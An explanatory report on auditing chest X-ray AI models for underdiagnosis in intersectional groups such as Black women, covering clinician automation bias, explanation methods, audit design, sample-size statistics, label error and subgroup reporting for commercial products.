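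A missed effusion in a Black woman looks like any other missed effusion, so the inequality is visible only in the miss rate across many cases. Suppose a radiologist has checked a model's answers on 20 X-rays of Black women who all have an effusion. She should expect 4 misses if the model misses 20% of effusions in this group, as it does in other patients, and 6 if it misses 30%. The table shows how often she would suspect bias under three rules of thumb.

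| Misses that make her suspect bias | Chance if the true rate is 20% | Chance if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 20% | 58% |
| 7 or more | 9% | 39% |
| 8 or more | 3% | 23% |

A rule strict enough to avoid most false alarms would fail to flag the biased model more than three times out of four. Even a count of exactly six misses is only 1.8 times as likely with the biased model as with the fair one.

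The 20 cases would also take a long time to collect. About 2.4% of CheXpert images show Black women, and about 21% of the test studies show an effusion. In a hospital with those rates, a radiologist who read 100 chest X-rays a day would need about 40 working days to see 20 Black women with effusions. In that time, the model would miss about 165 effusions in other patients. The radiologist would have to count misses by race, which radiologists can hardly tell from the image. She would also have to find each effusion herself, because she would not count those that she and the model both missed.

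### A trial with deliberately biased models

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomized experiment on whether clinicians resist a biased model. In the experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

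Each clinician first diagnosed two cases alone, then six with ratings from a model. For three of those six cases, the ratings came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also received heat maps, colored overlays marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia rating. Its heat maps highlighted bones instead of lungs.

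Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial cannot rule out a useful benefit, since 7 points would undo more than half of the harm. But even clinicians whose heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs did worse than they had with no AI.

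AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers considered other explanations, including a lack of training with the heat maps and the possibility that images are a poor way to explain a model.

The participants were not radiologists, and three biased ratings are too few for anyone to notice a pattern. The researchers measured diagnostic accuracy, so the results do not show how many clinicians suspected a problem. Responding to age instead of disease is a much cruder fault than a moderate difference in miss rates, so it should be easier to catch, though it also does more damage in each case.

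### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

Specialist training offers some protection against wrong advice, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from an AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

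| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When a model underdiagnoses, it wrongly reports nothing, and the radiologist must find the disease unprompted. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. Of the 60 mammograms in the test set, the AI had missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

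Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that when the AI missed a cancer, readers found it 39% of the time if they used the AI and 71% of the time if they read without it. Their eyes also paused on the image less often when they used the AI. They handled the AI's false alarms better, correctly clearing 39% of those cases with AI and 21% without. A model such as CheXzero, which tends to call certain patients healthy, would produce the kind of error that readers caught less often with AI than without. The study included only ten readers and 14 cancers that the AI missed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

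Studies of routine practice are much larger, but they leave it less certain whether the radiologist or the AI was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year.

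Most patients without an alert probably had no clot, so the high agreement on negative results does not by itself show overreliance. The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned when to trust the software, or that they were checking it less closely. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive results and others almost none, so a patient's protection against the model's mistakes depends partly on who reads the scan.

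EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a prospective study of four commercial software products for chest X-rays. They saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds per case but did not improve accuracy, and false positives increased.

### Explanations as a way to find an unknown shortcut

In the Michigan trial, the heat maps did little to help clinicians even though they highlighted the wrong part of the body. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects, which is harder. They planted the shortcuts themselves. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network learned to estimate bone age from the tag. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background.

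On hand X-rays with the tag, maps from four heat-map methods had similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map of the tag (1 means identical). But the maps also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it. All four methods performed poorly with the blurred background.

Someone who does not suspect the tag might examine only X-rays without one. On these images, three of the four methods gave fairly different maps for the faulty network and a normal one (0.35 to 0.39), so the shortcut did affect the maps. But a hospital has no normal version of its model to compare with, and a map of an image without a tag cannot highlight the tag.

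Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who were not warned of a possible shortcut gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5 without an explanation and 3 with one. Explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among people who knew about the shortcut and used a method that measures how much a model relies on a named concept.

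Race is probably harder to find this way than a hospital tag. Gichoya and colleagues found racial information all over the X-ray, so a heat map may have no single spot to highlight. A method that tests for a named concept works only if someone already suspects race and supplies examples labeled by race, and with those labels they could also compare error rates between racial groups directly.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation. Evidence from doctors is less encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps, but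 the additional gain from heat maps was not statistically significant.

Written explanations may work better. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI images. Some worked alone, and others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Radiologists given a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given only a diagnosis.

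Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors identify and correct errors, but their figures on wrong advice do not clearly support this. Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases when it came with a step-by-step explanation, and in 25% to 31% when it came with no explanation. When they were given a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they adopted a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases.

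The step-by-step advice was also right slightly more often than the plain diagnosis (80% of cases against 75%). It still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this difference, but no significant advantage in the cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong. The rates for wrong advice are uncertain because GPT-4 gave a wrong step-by-step diagnosis in only four of the 20 cases.

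### The case for expert review

Radiologists can easily recognize some shortcuts, such as a hospital tag or a chest drain, because these are visible and radiologists know that neither is a sign of disease. If a model detects pneumothorax only in patients who already have a drain, a radiologist reviewing the cases it missed may well notice that those patients have no drain.

Radiologists also have information that the model lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment that clinical context improved radiologists' performance on average, but AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which is a fault if the model is good but limits the harm if it is biased. This result contrasts with the mammography experiments, so radiologists do not always rely too much on AI. Whether they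 do may depend on the task and on how much they trust the software.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong AI advice had almost no effect on the diagnoses of 153 primary care physicians. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu attributes this to clinicians comparing the AI's answer with a diagnosis they have already formed, which lets them catch its mistakes.

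The difficulty of the task may also explain the result. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could change few correct answers. The Michigan clinicians started at 73%, which left many more correct answers that wrong advice could change. Experts have not always resisted wrong advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts made about as many errors as non-experts after wrong advice, even though they may have rated the advice as worse.

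Clinicians may defer less to an AI if they make their own diagnosis before seeing its answer. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, some physicians made their own diagnosis before receiving the AI's, and others received the AI's first. Xu and colleagues classed physicians as deferential if all their correct answers were on cases the AI had also got right. Among physicians who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. In the mammography results, readers working without the AI found 71% of the cancers it had missed, which also favors independent reading. A hospital that wants its radiologists to correct a model's misses should probably have them read the image first, although the software would then save less time.

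### Whether doctors and AI together have smaller gaps

Suppose a radiologist confirms every case of disease that the model detects and overlooks a share *r* of those it misses. Then

combined miss rate = r × model's miss rate

The mammography figures give an *r* of 0.61 for readers who use the AI and 0.29 for those who read alone. If a model misses 20% of disease in one group and 30% in another, an *r* of 0.61 gives combined miss rates of 12.2% and 18.3%, a gap of 6.1 points. An *r* of 0.29 gives 5.8% and 8.7%, a gap of 2.9 points. Review shrinks the gap in both cases, but overreliance makes the remaining gap about twice as large. In both cases, patients in the second group are still 50% more likely to go undiagnosed.

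Review can also widen the gap if doctors overlook a larger share of the model's misses in one group. With an *r* of 0.5 in the first group and 0.7 in the second, the combined rates are 10% and 21%, a gap of 11 points, which is larger than the model's own. The gap after review can therefore differ in size from the model's, and one can appear even when the model is fair.

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurately 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians diagnosed skin disease from photographs. When they worked alone, both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. They then received suggestions from a model that was right 47% of the time and about equally accurate on all skin tones.

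The primary care physicians' leading diagnosis was right 13% of the time without the model's help and 22% with it, but the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin widened by five percentage points. The dermatologists also improved, and their gap did not widen significantly. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, and are therefore less able to judge the model's suggestions in those cases.

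Xu and colleagues got a better result with a model designed to perform evenly across skin tones, whose suggestions were right about 79% of the time. The gap among primary care physicians fell from 4.6 to 2.9 points, but neither gap was statistically significant, so the narrowing may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues argue from the two experiments that accurate advice narrows gaps and mediocre advice widens them, because doctors are more likely to accept wrong suggestions on cases they find difficult.

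These results do not transfer directly to chest X-rays. A dermatologist can see skin tone in a photograph, but a radiologist can hardly tell race from an X-ray and so cannot take extra care with the patients whose disease the model tends to miss. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that researchers have largely studied fairness and human-AI cooperation separately. It proposes a system that accounts for differences in the model's reliability between groups when choosing which cases to leave to a doctor, without needing the patient's group as an input during use.

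### One case, a sample and an audit

A radiologist who reads a single X-ray can correct a missed effusion but learns almost nothing about the model's miss rate. Reviewing a random sample helps estimate the overall rate but is much less useful for small groups. At CheXpert's proportions, a sample of 1,000 X-rays would contain about 210 effusions, enough to estimate the overall miss rate fairly well. Only about five of those effusions would be in Black women. On average, the model would miss one of the five if its miss rate for Black women were 20%, and one or two if it were 30%, so a reviewer could not reliably tell these rates apart.

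An auditor who has each patient's recorded race and a reliable diagnosis can compare the model's miss rates across racial groups over hundreds of cases, even if nobody can recognize race in an X-ray or identify the feature that misleads the model. The diagnosis should come from a source that the model did not influence, such as a later CT scan, because a radiologist who accepted the model's negative answer would have recorded the patient as healthy. Radiologists can then examine the missed cases for a cause, such as faint disease or a particular X-ray view.

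Hall quotes an editorial on the mammography experiment in which the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate dataset representative of its own patients. Such a test would show a gap between groups only if the institution also broke down the errors by group.

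## How to design an audit that can find intersectional bias

If auditors choose the groups, the threshold and the measure of error after seeing the results, they can find almost any gap, or none. They need to settle these choices first. One workable order is:

1. State how the hospital will use the model and which error would harm patients most.
2. Choose the groups to compare, including combined groups such as Black women, and the smallest gap that would matter.
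3. Obtain each patient's recorded sex, age and race, and a reliable diagnosis.
4. Fix the decision threshold at the value the hospital will use, without looking at the test patients.
5. Measure AUC, missed disease and false alarms separately for each group.
6. Check whether age, X-ray view or other differences between the groups explain the gaps.
7. Carry out these steps on the hospital's own patients, because a model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another.
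8. Repeat the audit after deployment.

The clinical use determines which error rate matters most. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) works this out for several hospital alerts. For sepsis, it uses the share of missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because an untreated patient can die within hours and staff learn to ignore a system that raises too many alarms. The same reasoning suits X-ray triage, where the audit should compare rates of missed disease at a false-alarm rate that radiologists can handle.

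Some common measures are unsuitable for comparing groups. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, warn that the F1 score depends on how common a disease is and the usual measure of calibration error depends on sample size. A small group can therefore appear worse calibrated than a large one even if the model is equally well calibrated for both.

Controlling for other explanations leaves less data for each comparison, which makes differences harder to detect. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared racial groups within each hospital, a difference in AUC had to exceed about 0.07 to be significant in the typical model. When they also held X-ray view and age constant, it had to exceed 0.14. An audit should also report the unadjusted gap, because a missed disease harms a patient just as much when her age explains the error.

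### Why separate checks by sex and race are not enough

A model can pass a check by sex and a check by race with no gap at all and still fail Black women. Suppose four groups have equal numbers of sick patients and the model misses disease at these rates:

| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| White patients | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| All patients | 20% | 20% | 20% |

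In this example, the model misses disease three times as often in Black women as in white women or Black men, but the totals by race and by sex don't show this because the high and low rates average out. Real data are rarely so symmetrical, but the totals still only loosely limit the miss rate in each combination of race and sex. If a model misses 20% of disease in Black patients, it could miss up to 40% in Black women if women make up half of the Black patients with disease, and up to 100% if they make up a fifth.

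Auditors may also want to know whether Black women fare worse than the separate effects of race and sex would predict. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, propose testing this, because the answer can guide the collection of new training data. The extra effect of the combination is

extra effect = (Black women − white women) − (Black men − white men)

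Suppose the miss rate is 20% for white men and 25% for both white women and Black men. If the effects of sex and race simply added together, the rate for Black women would be 30%, so a measured rate of 40% would mean the combination has an extra effect of 10 points. An audit should report the gap between Black women and white men even if there is no extra effect, because a rate of 30% is still 10 points worse than the rate for white men.

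### How many patients an audit needs

If a model misses 3 of 10 effusions in Black women, its FNR for them is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 60%. This is the Wilson interval, which works better in small samples than the textbook formula:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of patients with the finding, and *z* is 1.96. With 100 such patients, a measured rate of 30% would have an interval of 22% to 40%.

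To plan an audit, one needs the number of cases that would reveal a gap of a given size. For two groups of equal size with true miss rates *p₁* and *p₂*, it is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80% power). In the last column of the table, Black women make up 5% of patients, and 10% of these women have the finding.

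| True miss rates | Positive cases needed in each group | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 | 218,000 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 58,000 |
| 20% and 40% | 80 | 16,000 |
| 20% and 50% | 36 | 7,200 |

An audit can reduce these numbers by comparing Black women with all other patients, because the larger group's miss rate can then be estimated almost exactly. To tell a 20% miss rate from a 30% one, it would need about 170 positive cases among Black women, or 34,000 patients. Testing whether the combination of race and sex has an extra effect takes more cases. If the model misses 30% of disease in Black women and 20% in each of three other groups of the same size, detecting the extra 10 points takes about 540 positive cases in each group.

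Even large datasets contain few members of some combined groups. In Herlihy and colleagues' sample of 5,000 patients with diabetes, only six of the 620 women over 80 were Hispanic. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two kinds of clinical prediction model, but only 57 of 156 subgroups were large enough for the comparison.

If a group is too small, no result can show a disparity. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the minimum size for comparing how often an algorithm gives people a negative decision. If 90% of the whole population receive one, a group with fewer than 35 members cannot provide evidence of a higher rate, even if every member receives a negative decision. For small groups, they recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior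 assumption about the rate. These remain valid in small samples but can be wide when there is little data. For 3 misses in 10, with every rate assumed equally likely beforehand, the interval runs from 11% to 61%.

An audit that finds no significant gap has not shown that the model is fair. Roy and colleagues point out that the result looks the same whether there is no gap, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected the same planted gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends labeling such small groups "unresolved" and reporting the smallest gap the audit could have detected.

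To show that two groups fare about equally, auditors need to set a tolerable gap in advance and test whether the true gap is smaller, as Lotfinia and colleagues suggest for AUC. If the true miss rate is 20% in both groups, auditors need about 270 positive cases per group to show that the gap is below 10 percentage points, and about 1,100 to show it is below 5.

### Repeated X-rays and repeated tests

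The calculations above count patients, but most chest X-ray datasets contain several images of the same person. If a model misses an effusion on one image, it will probably miss it on the next. When each patient contributes *m* images and the errors on them have a correlation of *r*, the images provide as much information as

images / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

independent ones. For example, 300 images from 100 patients with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 150.

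Resampling whole patients, with all of their images, accounts for the correlation between images of the same patient without requiring an estimate of it. The middle 95% of the gaps between two named groups across a thousand resamples form the interval. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this approach by shuffling the race labels, after which only 5% of comparisons should be significant by chance. Treating images as independent flagged 13% of AUC comparisons, 21% of sensitivity comparisons, and an even larger share of FPR comparisons. Resampling patients flagged 6% to 7%.

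Resampling fails in very small groups. If a model misses none of 10 cases, every resample also has a miss rate of zero, so the resulting interval is 0% to 0%, whereas the Wilson interval for the same data is 0% to 28%. Keeping one image per patient and using the Wilson formula is safer for groups of this size.

Testing many groups creates false alarms. If a fair model is tested 40 times independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant gap is 87%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's version is less strict. It compares the smallest P value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first P value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags, which suits a broad search.

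Correcting for multiple tests makes real gaps harder to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 20% from one of 30% takes about 290 positive cases per group without a correction, about 390 with a Bonferroni correction for three tests, and about 610 with one for 40 tests. Auditors should therefore choose a few important comparisons in advance, including one for Black women, and treat any other gaps as tentative until confirmed in new patients.

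### Ways to study small groups

Researchers often leave small groups out. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, for instance, limited its racial comparison to Black and white patients because its samples of other racial groups were too small. This avoids unreliable estimates but leaves the model's performance for the excluded patients unknown.

Hospitals can pool their data instead. They should calculate the gap within each hospital and average the results, because merging all the patients into one group can make a difference between hospitals look like a difference between races. An average can hide gaps that run in opposite directions, so the report should also include each hospital's result.

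An enriched sample includes more patients from small groups than a random sample of the same size would. Sutariya and Petersen built one from MIMIC-CXR by drawing 35 positive cases of each of 11 labels, where available, from each of five racial groups. The sample has only 1,757 images, far fewer than a random sample would need to include as many cases from the smallest groups. But 35 cases per group are enough to detect only a very large gap, such as 20% against 50%. Enriching for disease also means that most people without an effusion in this sample have some other abnormality, so the model may raise more false alarms than it would in ordinary practice.

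Herlihy and colleagues get more from the existing data by fitting one regression to the error rates of all groups. It has terms for each sex, age band, race and exact combination of these, and a penalty pulls each term toward zero unless the data support it. The resulting estimates range from each group's raw rate with no penalty to the same rate for every group with a very strong one. On the diabetes data, its estimates were much more accurate than raw rates for groups of 25 or fewer, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower.

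The risk is easiest to see in a simpler method that they also tested, which moves each group's rate toward the average:

estimate = average + w × (group's rate − average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups, and σ² is the variance due to chance in this group's measured rate. Suppose the average miss rate is 20%, true rates usually differ from it by about 5 points, and the model misses 5 of 10 cases in Black women. Then *w* is about 0.14, and the estimate for Black women is 24% instead of 50%. With 100 misses in 200 cases, the estimate would be 43%. An estimate of 24% is a sensible guess if Black women are a typical group, but the audit is supposed to find out whether they are, so it should report the raw count next to any such estimate.

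When a group is too small for any of these methods, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends using other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how they relate to the protected attribute.

### The meval toolbox and searches for unknown groups

Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox, meval, automates much of the statistical work. It needs only a table of model predictions, true labels and patient attributes, so a hospital can audit a commercial product without access to its internals. The user sets the minimum group size and the number of attributes to combine. The toolbox calculates Wilson intervals for error rates, tests each gap by shuffling patients between groups, and applies Holm's correction.

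To limit the number of tests, meval compares each group with patients who differ from it in every attribute. For example, it would compare Black women with men who are not Black, and leave out Black men and white women. If a model misses disease in 30% of women and 20% of men, whatever their race, the test could flag Black women even though race makes no difference. A flagged group therefore needs a follow-up comparison with groups that differ from it in only one attribute.

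In the demonstration on MIMIC-CXR, a standard network's specificity for "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups, but its AUC did not. The demonstration did not cover combinations of race and sex.

An audit of preset groups can miss a problem that nobody thought to look for. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a way to search for poorly served groups automatically. They trained a network to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert images and then took four steps:

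1. They used CLIP, a general image-text model, to turn each X-ray into an embedding.
2. They combined the embeddings with the network's own predictions and sorted the validation images into 15 clusters.
3. They assigned 22,281 test images to those clusters and compared the network's errors in each cluster with its errors on all other images.
4. They used recorded attributes, such as sex, X-ray view and medical devices, to describe what the images in each cluster had in common.

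Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, compared with 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded attributes. One cluster contained many patients with pacemakers, which suggests a shortcut. Another, associated with men who had a high body-mass index, had a sensitivity of 10%.

The range is wide partly because the clusters depend on the network's predictions. Sorting any model's images into positive and negative calls gives a sensitivity of 100% in one group and 0% in the other, even if the model is perfectly fair. AUC is less affected by this problem, and it differed significantly in only one of the 15 clusters. That cluster consisted mostly of images with high scores. The significance tests also treated images as independent.

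Race had little association with the clusters, except that one cluster had a notable association with the Pacific Islander category. An earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), also found that clusters of chest X-rays did not align well with sex, age or ethnicity. Searching for clusters can uncover pacemakers or unusual views, but it cannot replace directly testing the results for Black women. Some clusters have no recognizable theme, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that such groups may be "clinically opaque". Bissoto and colleagues suggest still sending patients in these clusters to a specialist, because the error rate is known to be high even when the cause is unknown.

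### Whether radiologists' labels can serve as the truth

Errors in the labels can create a gap or hide one. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones, such as doctors overlooking a disease more often in one group.

Even random labeling errors can mislead an audit. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients differ only in how common the disease is. In both groups, the model misses 20% of patients with the disease and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy patients, and the labels wrongly mark 5% of healthy patients as ill.

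| | 10% are ill | 30% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 100 | 300 |
| Healthy patients labeled ill | 45 | 35 |
| Ill patients whom the model misses | 20 | 60 |
| Mislabeled healthy patients whom the model correctly clears | about 41 | about 32 |
| **Measured miss rate** | **42%** | **27%** |

The audit would report a 15-point gap for a model that has none. False labels distort the results more where the disease is rare, because they make up a larger share of the apparent cases. Women, younger patients and Black patients are more often healthy in the Boston data, so this error could exaggerate the underdiagnosis gaps there.

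Systematic errors can have the opposite effect, as Bernhardt and colleagues warned. If doctors overlook a share *u* of one group's disease, and the model has learned to miss the same cases, then

true miss rate = u + (1 − u) × measured miss rate

If both groups have a measured rate of 20% and *u* is 10% in one of them, the true rates are 28% and 20%, but the audit shows no gap.

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, measured the effect of poor labels in a study of breast MRI scans. Their model outlined tumors less accurately in younger women. On a scale from 0 to 1, the accuracy gap between age groups was 0.040 when they compared the model's outlines with experts' drawings, and 0.056 when they compared them with another program's outlines. Auditors who relied on the automatic labels would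 have overstated the gap by 40%.

For chest X-rays, the best practical reference is a panel of radiologists who read the images without the original report or the patient's record. They can hardly tell a patient's race from the image, so they are unlikely to apply a different standard to Black patients, as a doctor who knows the patient might. But they may all overlook disease that is harder to see in one group, and a majority vote does not correct a shared error. Comparing a model's output with the panel's labels can therefore reveal disease that the model misses and radiologists would find, but not how much disease both miss.

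A later CT scan can reveal some of those cases, but doctors order CT scans only for some patients. If they order fewer for Black women, the comparison will be biased too. A reasonable compromise is to have a panel reread a random sample from each group and to use CT results as a second check where they exist. If a program extracted the labels from reports, auditors should also compare its error rate between groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that this had not been done for the common programs.

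### Whether to probe the model for demographics

A probe shows whether a model's embeddings encode race, but not whether the model uses it. The best reason to include a probe in an audit comes from an experiment in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025). The researchers relabeled a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative, trained models on these labels and tested them on correct ones. When a classifier's AUC for separating the groups was below 0.9, the false labels did no significant harm, because the models learned the signs of disease from the other group. When the groups were easier to separate, accuracy fell more in the mislabeled group.

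A probe might therefore indicate how vulnerable a group is to biased labels. But for race, the result can fall on either side of 0.9 depending on the method. The probe that Yang and colleagues trained on CheXzero's embeddings reached 0.78 for Black patients, while networks that Gichoya and colleagues trained specifically to recognize race reached 0.98.

Tests for the cause of a gap can also fail without warning. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic and tested it on simulated patient records, where it correctly identified the cause in all 144 cases. When they gave it the wrong proxies for the protected attribute, it missed all 48 cases in which the model caused the gap, and nothing in its output revealed the failure. A probe is useful for investigating a gap after an audit has found one, but a probe score should not decide whether a model passes or fails.

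### Whether to rank attributes by their link to disease

Kim and colleagues propose that auditors start with the attributes most strongly associated with each finding among the hospital's own patients. They base this on their removal experiment, in which such attributes affected AUC most. Ranking attributes this way takes little computation and could lead auditors to consider an illness that an audit limited to sex, age and race would leave out.

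The ranking is a poor way to choose which patients to protect. Sex had only a weak average association with the ten findings, and race was associated mainly with a few of them. An auditor who followed the ranking could therefore leave out sex, and leave out race for many findings. The ranking also covers only single attributes, not combinations. Kim and colleagues advise using it alongside analyses of protected attributes.

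The evidence for it comes from one hospital with many severely ill patients. Stronger associations went with larger effects on AUC for nine of the ten findings, but a formula fitted to the other findings usefully predicted the size of the effects for only six. The odds ratios are better suited to step 6 of the audit. For example, if heart failure is strongly linked to effusion and more common in one group, auditors should compare the groups separately among patients with heart failure and patients without it.

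### Audits after deployment

A gap can appear after a model passes its first audit, for example when the hospital replaces its scanners or the supplier updates the software. Hospitals can watch for this with a CUSUM chart, which adds up how far each new measurement exceeds the expected level and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on the sample of patients than on the disease. A limit that worked for one set of patients did not work reliably for another, so each hospital would have to set its own.

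Small groups make monitoring slow. A hospital that X-rays 30,000 patients a year would need almost two years to collect the 58,000 in the example above. Tracking the share of each group that the model classifies as positive gives an earlier warning, because it requires no confirmed diagnoses. A sudden drop among Black women could mean that fewer of them are ill, but it would be a good reason for radiologists to reread a sample of these women's X-rays.

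## What regulators require and what developers disclose

CheXzero is a research model, so its gaps are not evidence about any product a hospital can buy. Commercial products use different training images, labels and thresholds, each of which can change which patients a model misses. A hospital that wants to know whether a product misses more disease in Black women has to find a test of that product or run one itself.

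### Published tests of commercial products

Few published tests of commercial radiology AI break down their results by patient group. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) searched a register of European-certified products and a medical literature database in November 2024. They found 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. The table shows how many of these studies described their patients by sex, age or race, and how many reported performance for each group.

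| | Gave the number of patients in each group | Gave the product's results for each group | Gave both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |
| At least one of these | 392 | 83 | 77 |

Walston and colleagues did not count how many studies reported results for combined groups, such as Black women. Presumably at most nine of the 545 studies reported results for Black women, since only nine reported results by race.

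Recent studies were not significantly more likely than older ones to report results by group. The 269 studies with at least one author directly tied to the manufacturer, such as through employment or stock options, reported group results about as often as the 276 with no evident tie.

Chest X-ray studies did better than most, as 24 of 79 reported results for at least one kind of group. So did 16 of the 34 studies of Lunit Insight CXR, the most frequently tested product. Walston and colleagues counted these results without pooling them, so the review does not show whether Lunit's product performs differently across groups or by how much.

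An overall result, like an audit's totals by race or by sex, only loosely limits the result for a smaller group. Walston and colleagues calculate the lowest sensitivity (1 − FNR) that a group could have as

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / *x*

where *x* is the group's share of the patients. Strictly, *x* should be its share of the patients who have the disease, because sensitivity ignores everyone else. Across 27 studies, the Lunit product's sensitivity averaged 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. Its sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as 66%, if it detected every case in men. For a group that makes up 2.4% of patients, as Black women do in CheXpert, the lower limit is zero unless the overall sensitivity is above 97.6%. These are arithmetical limits, and nothing suggests that the product's real performance is close to them.

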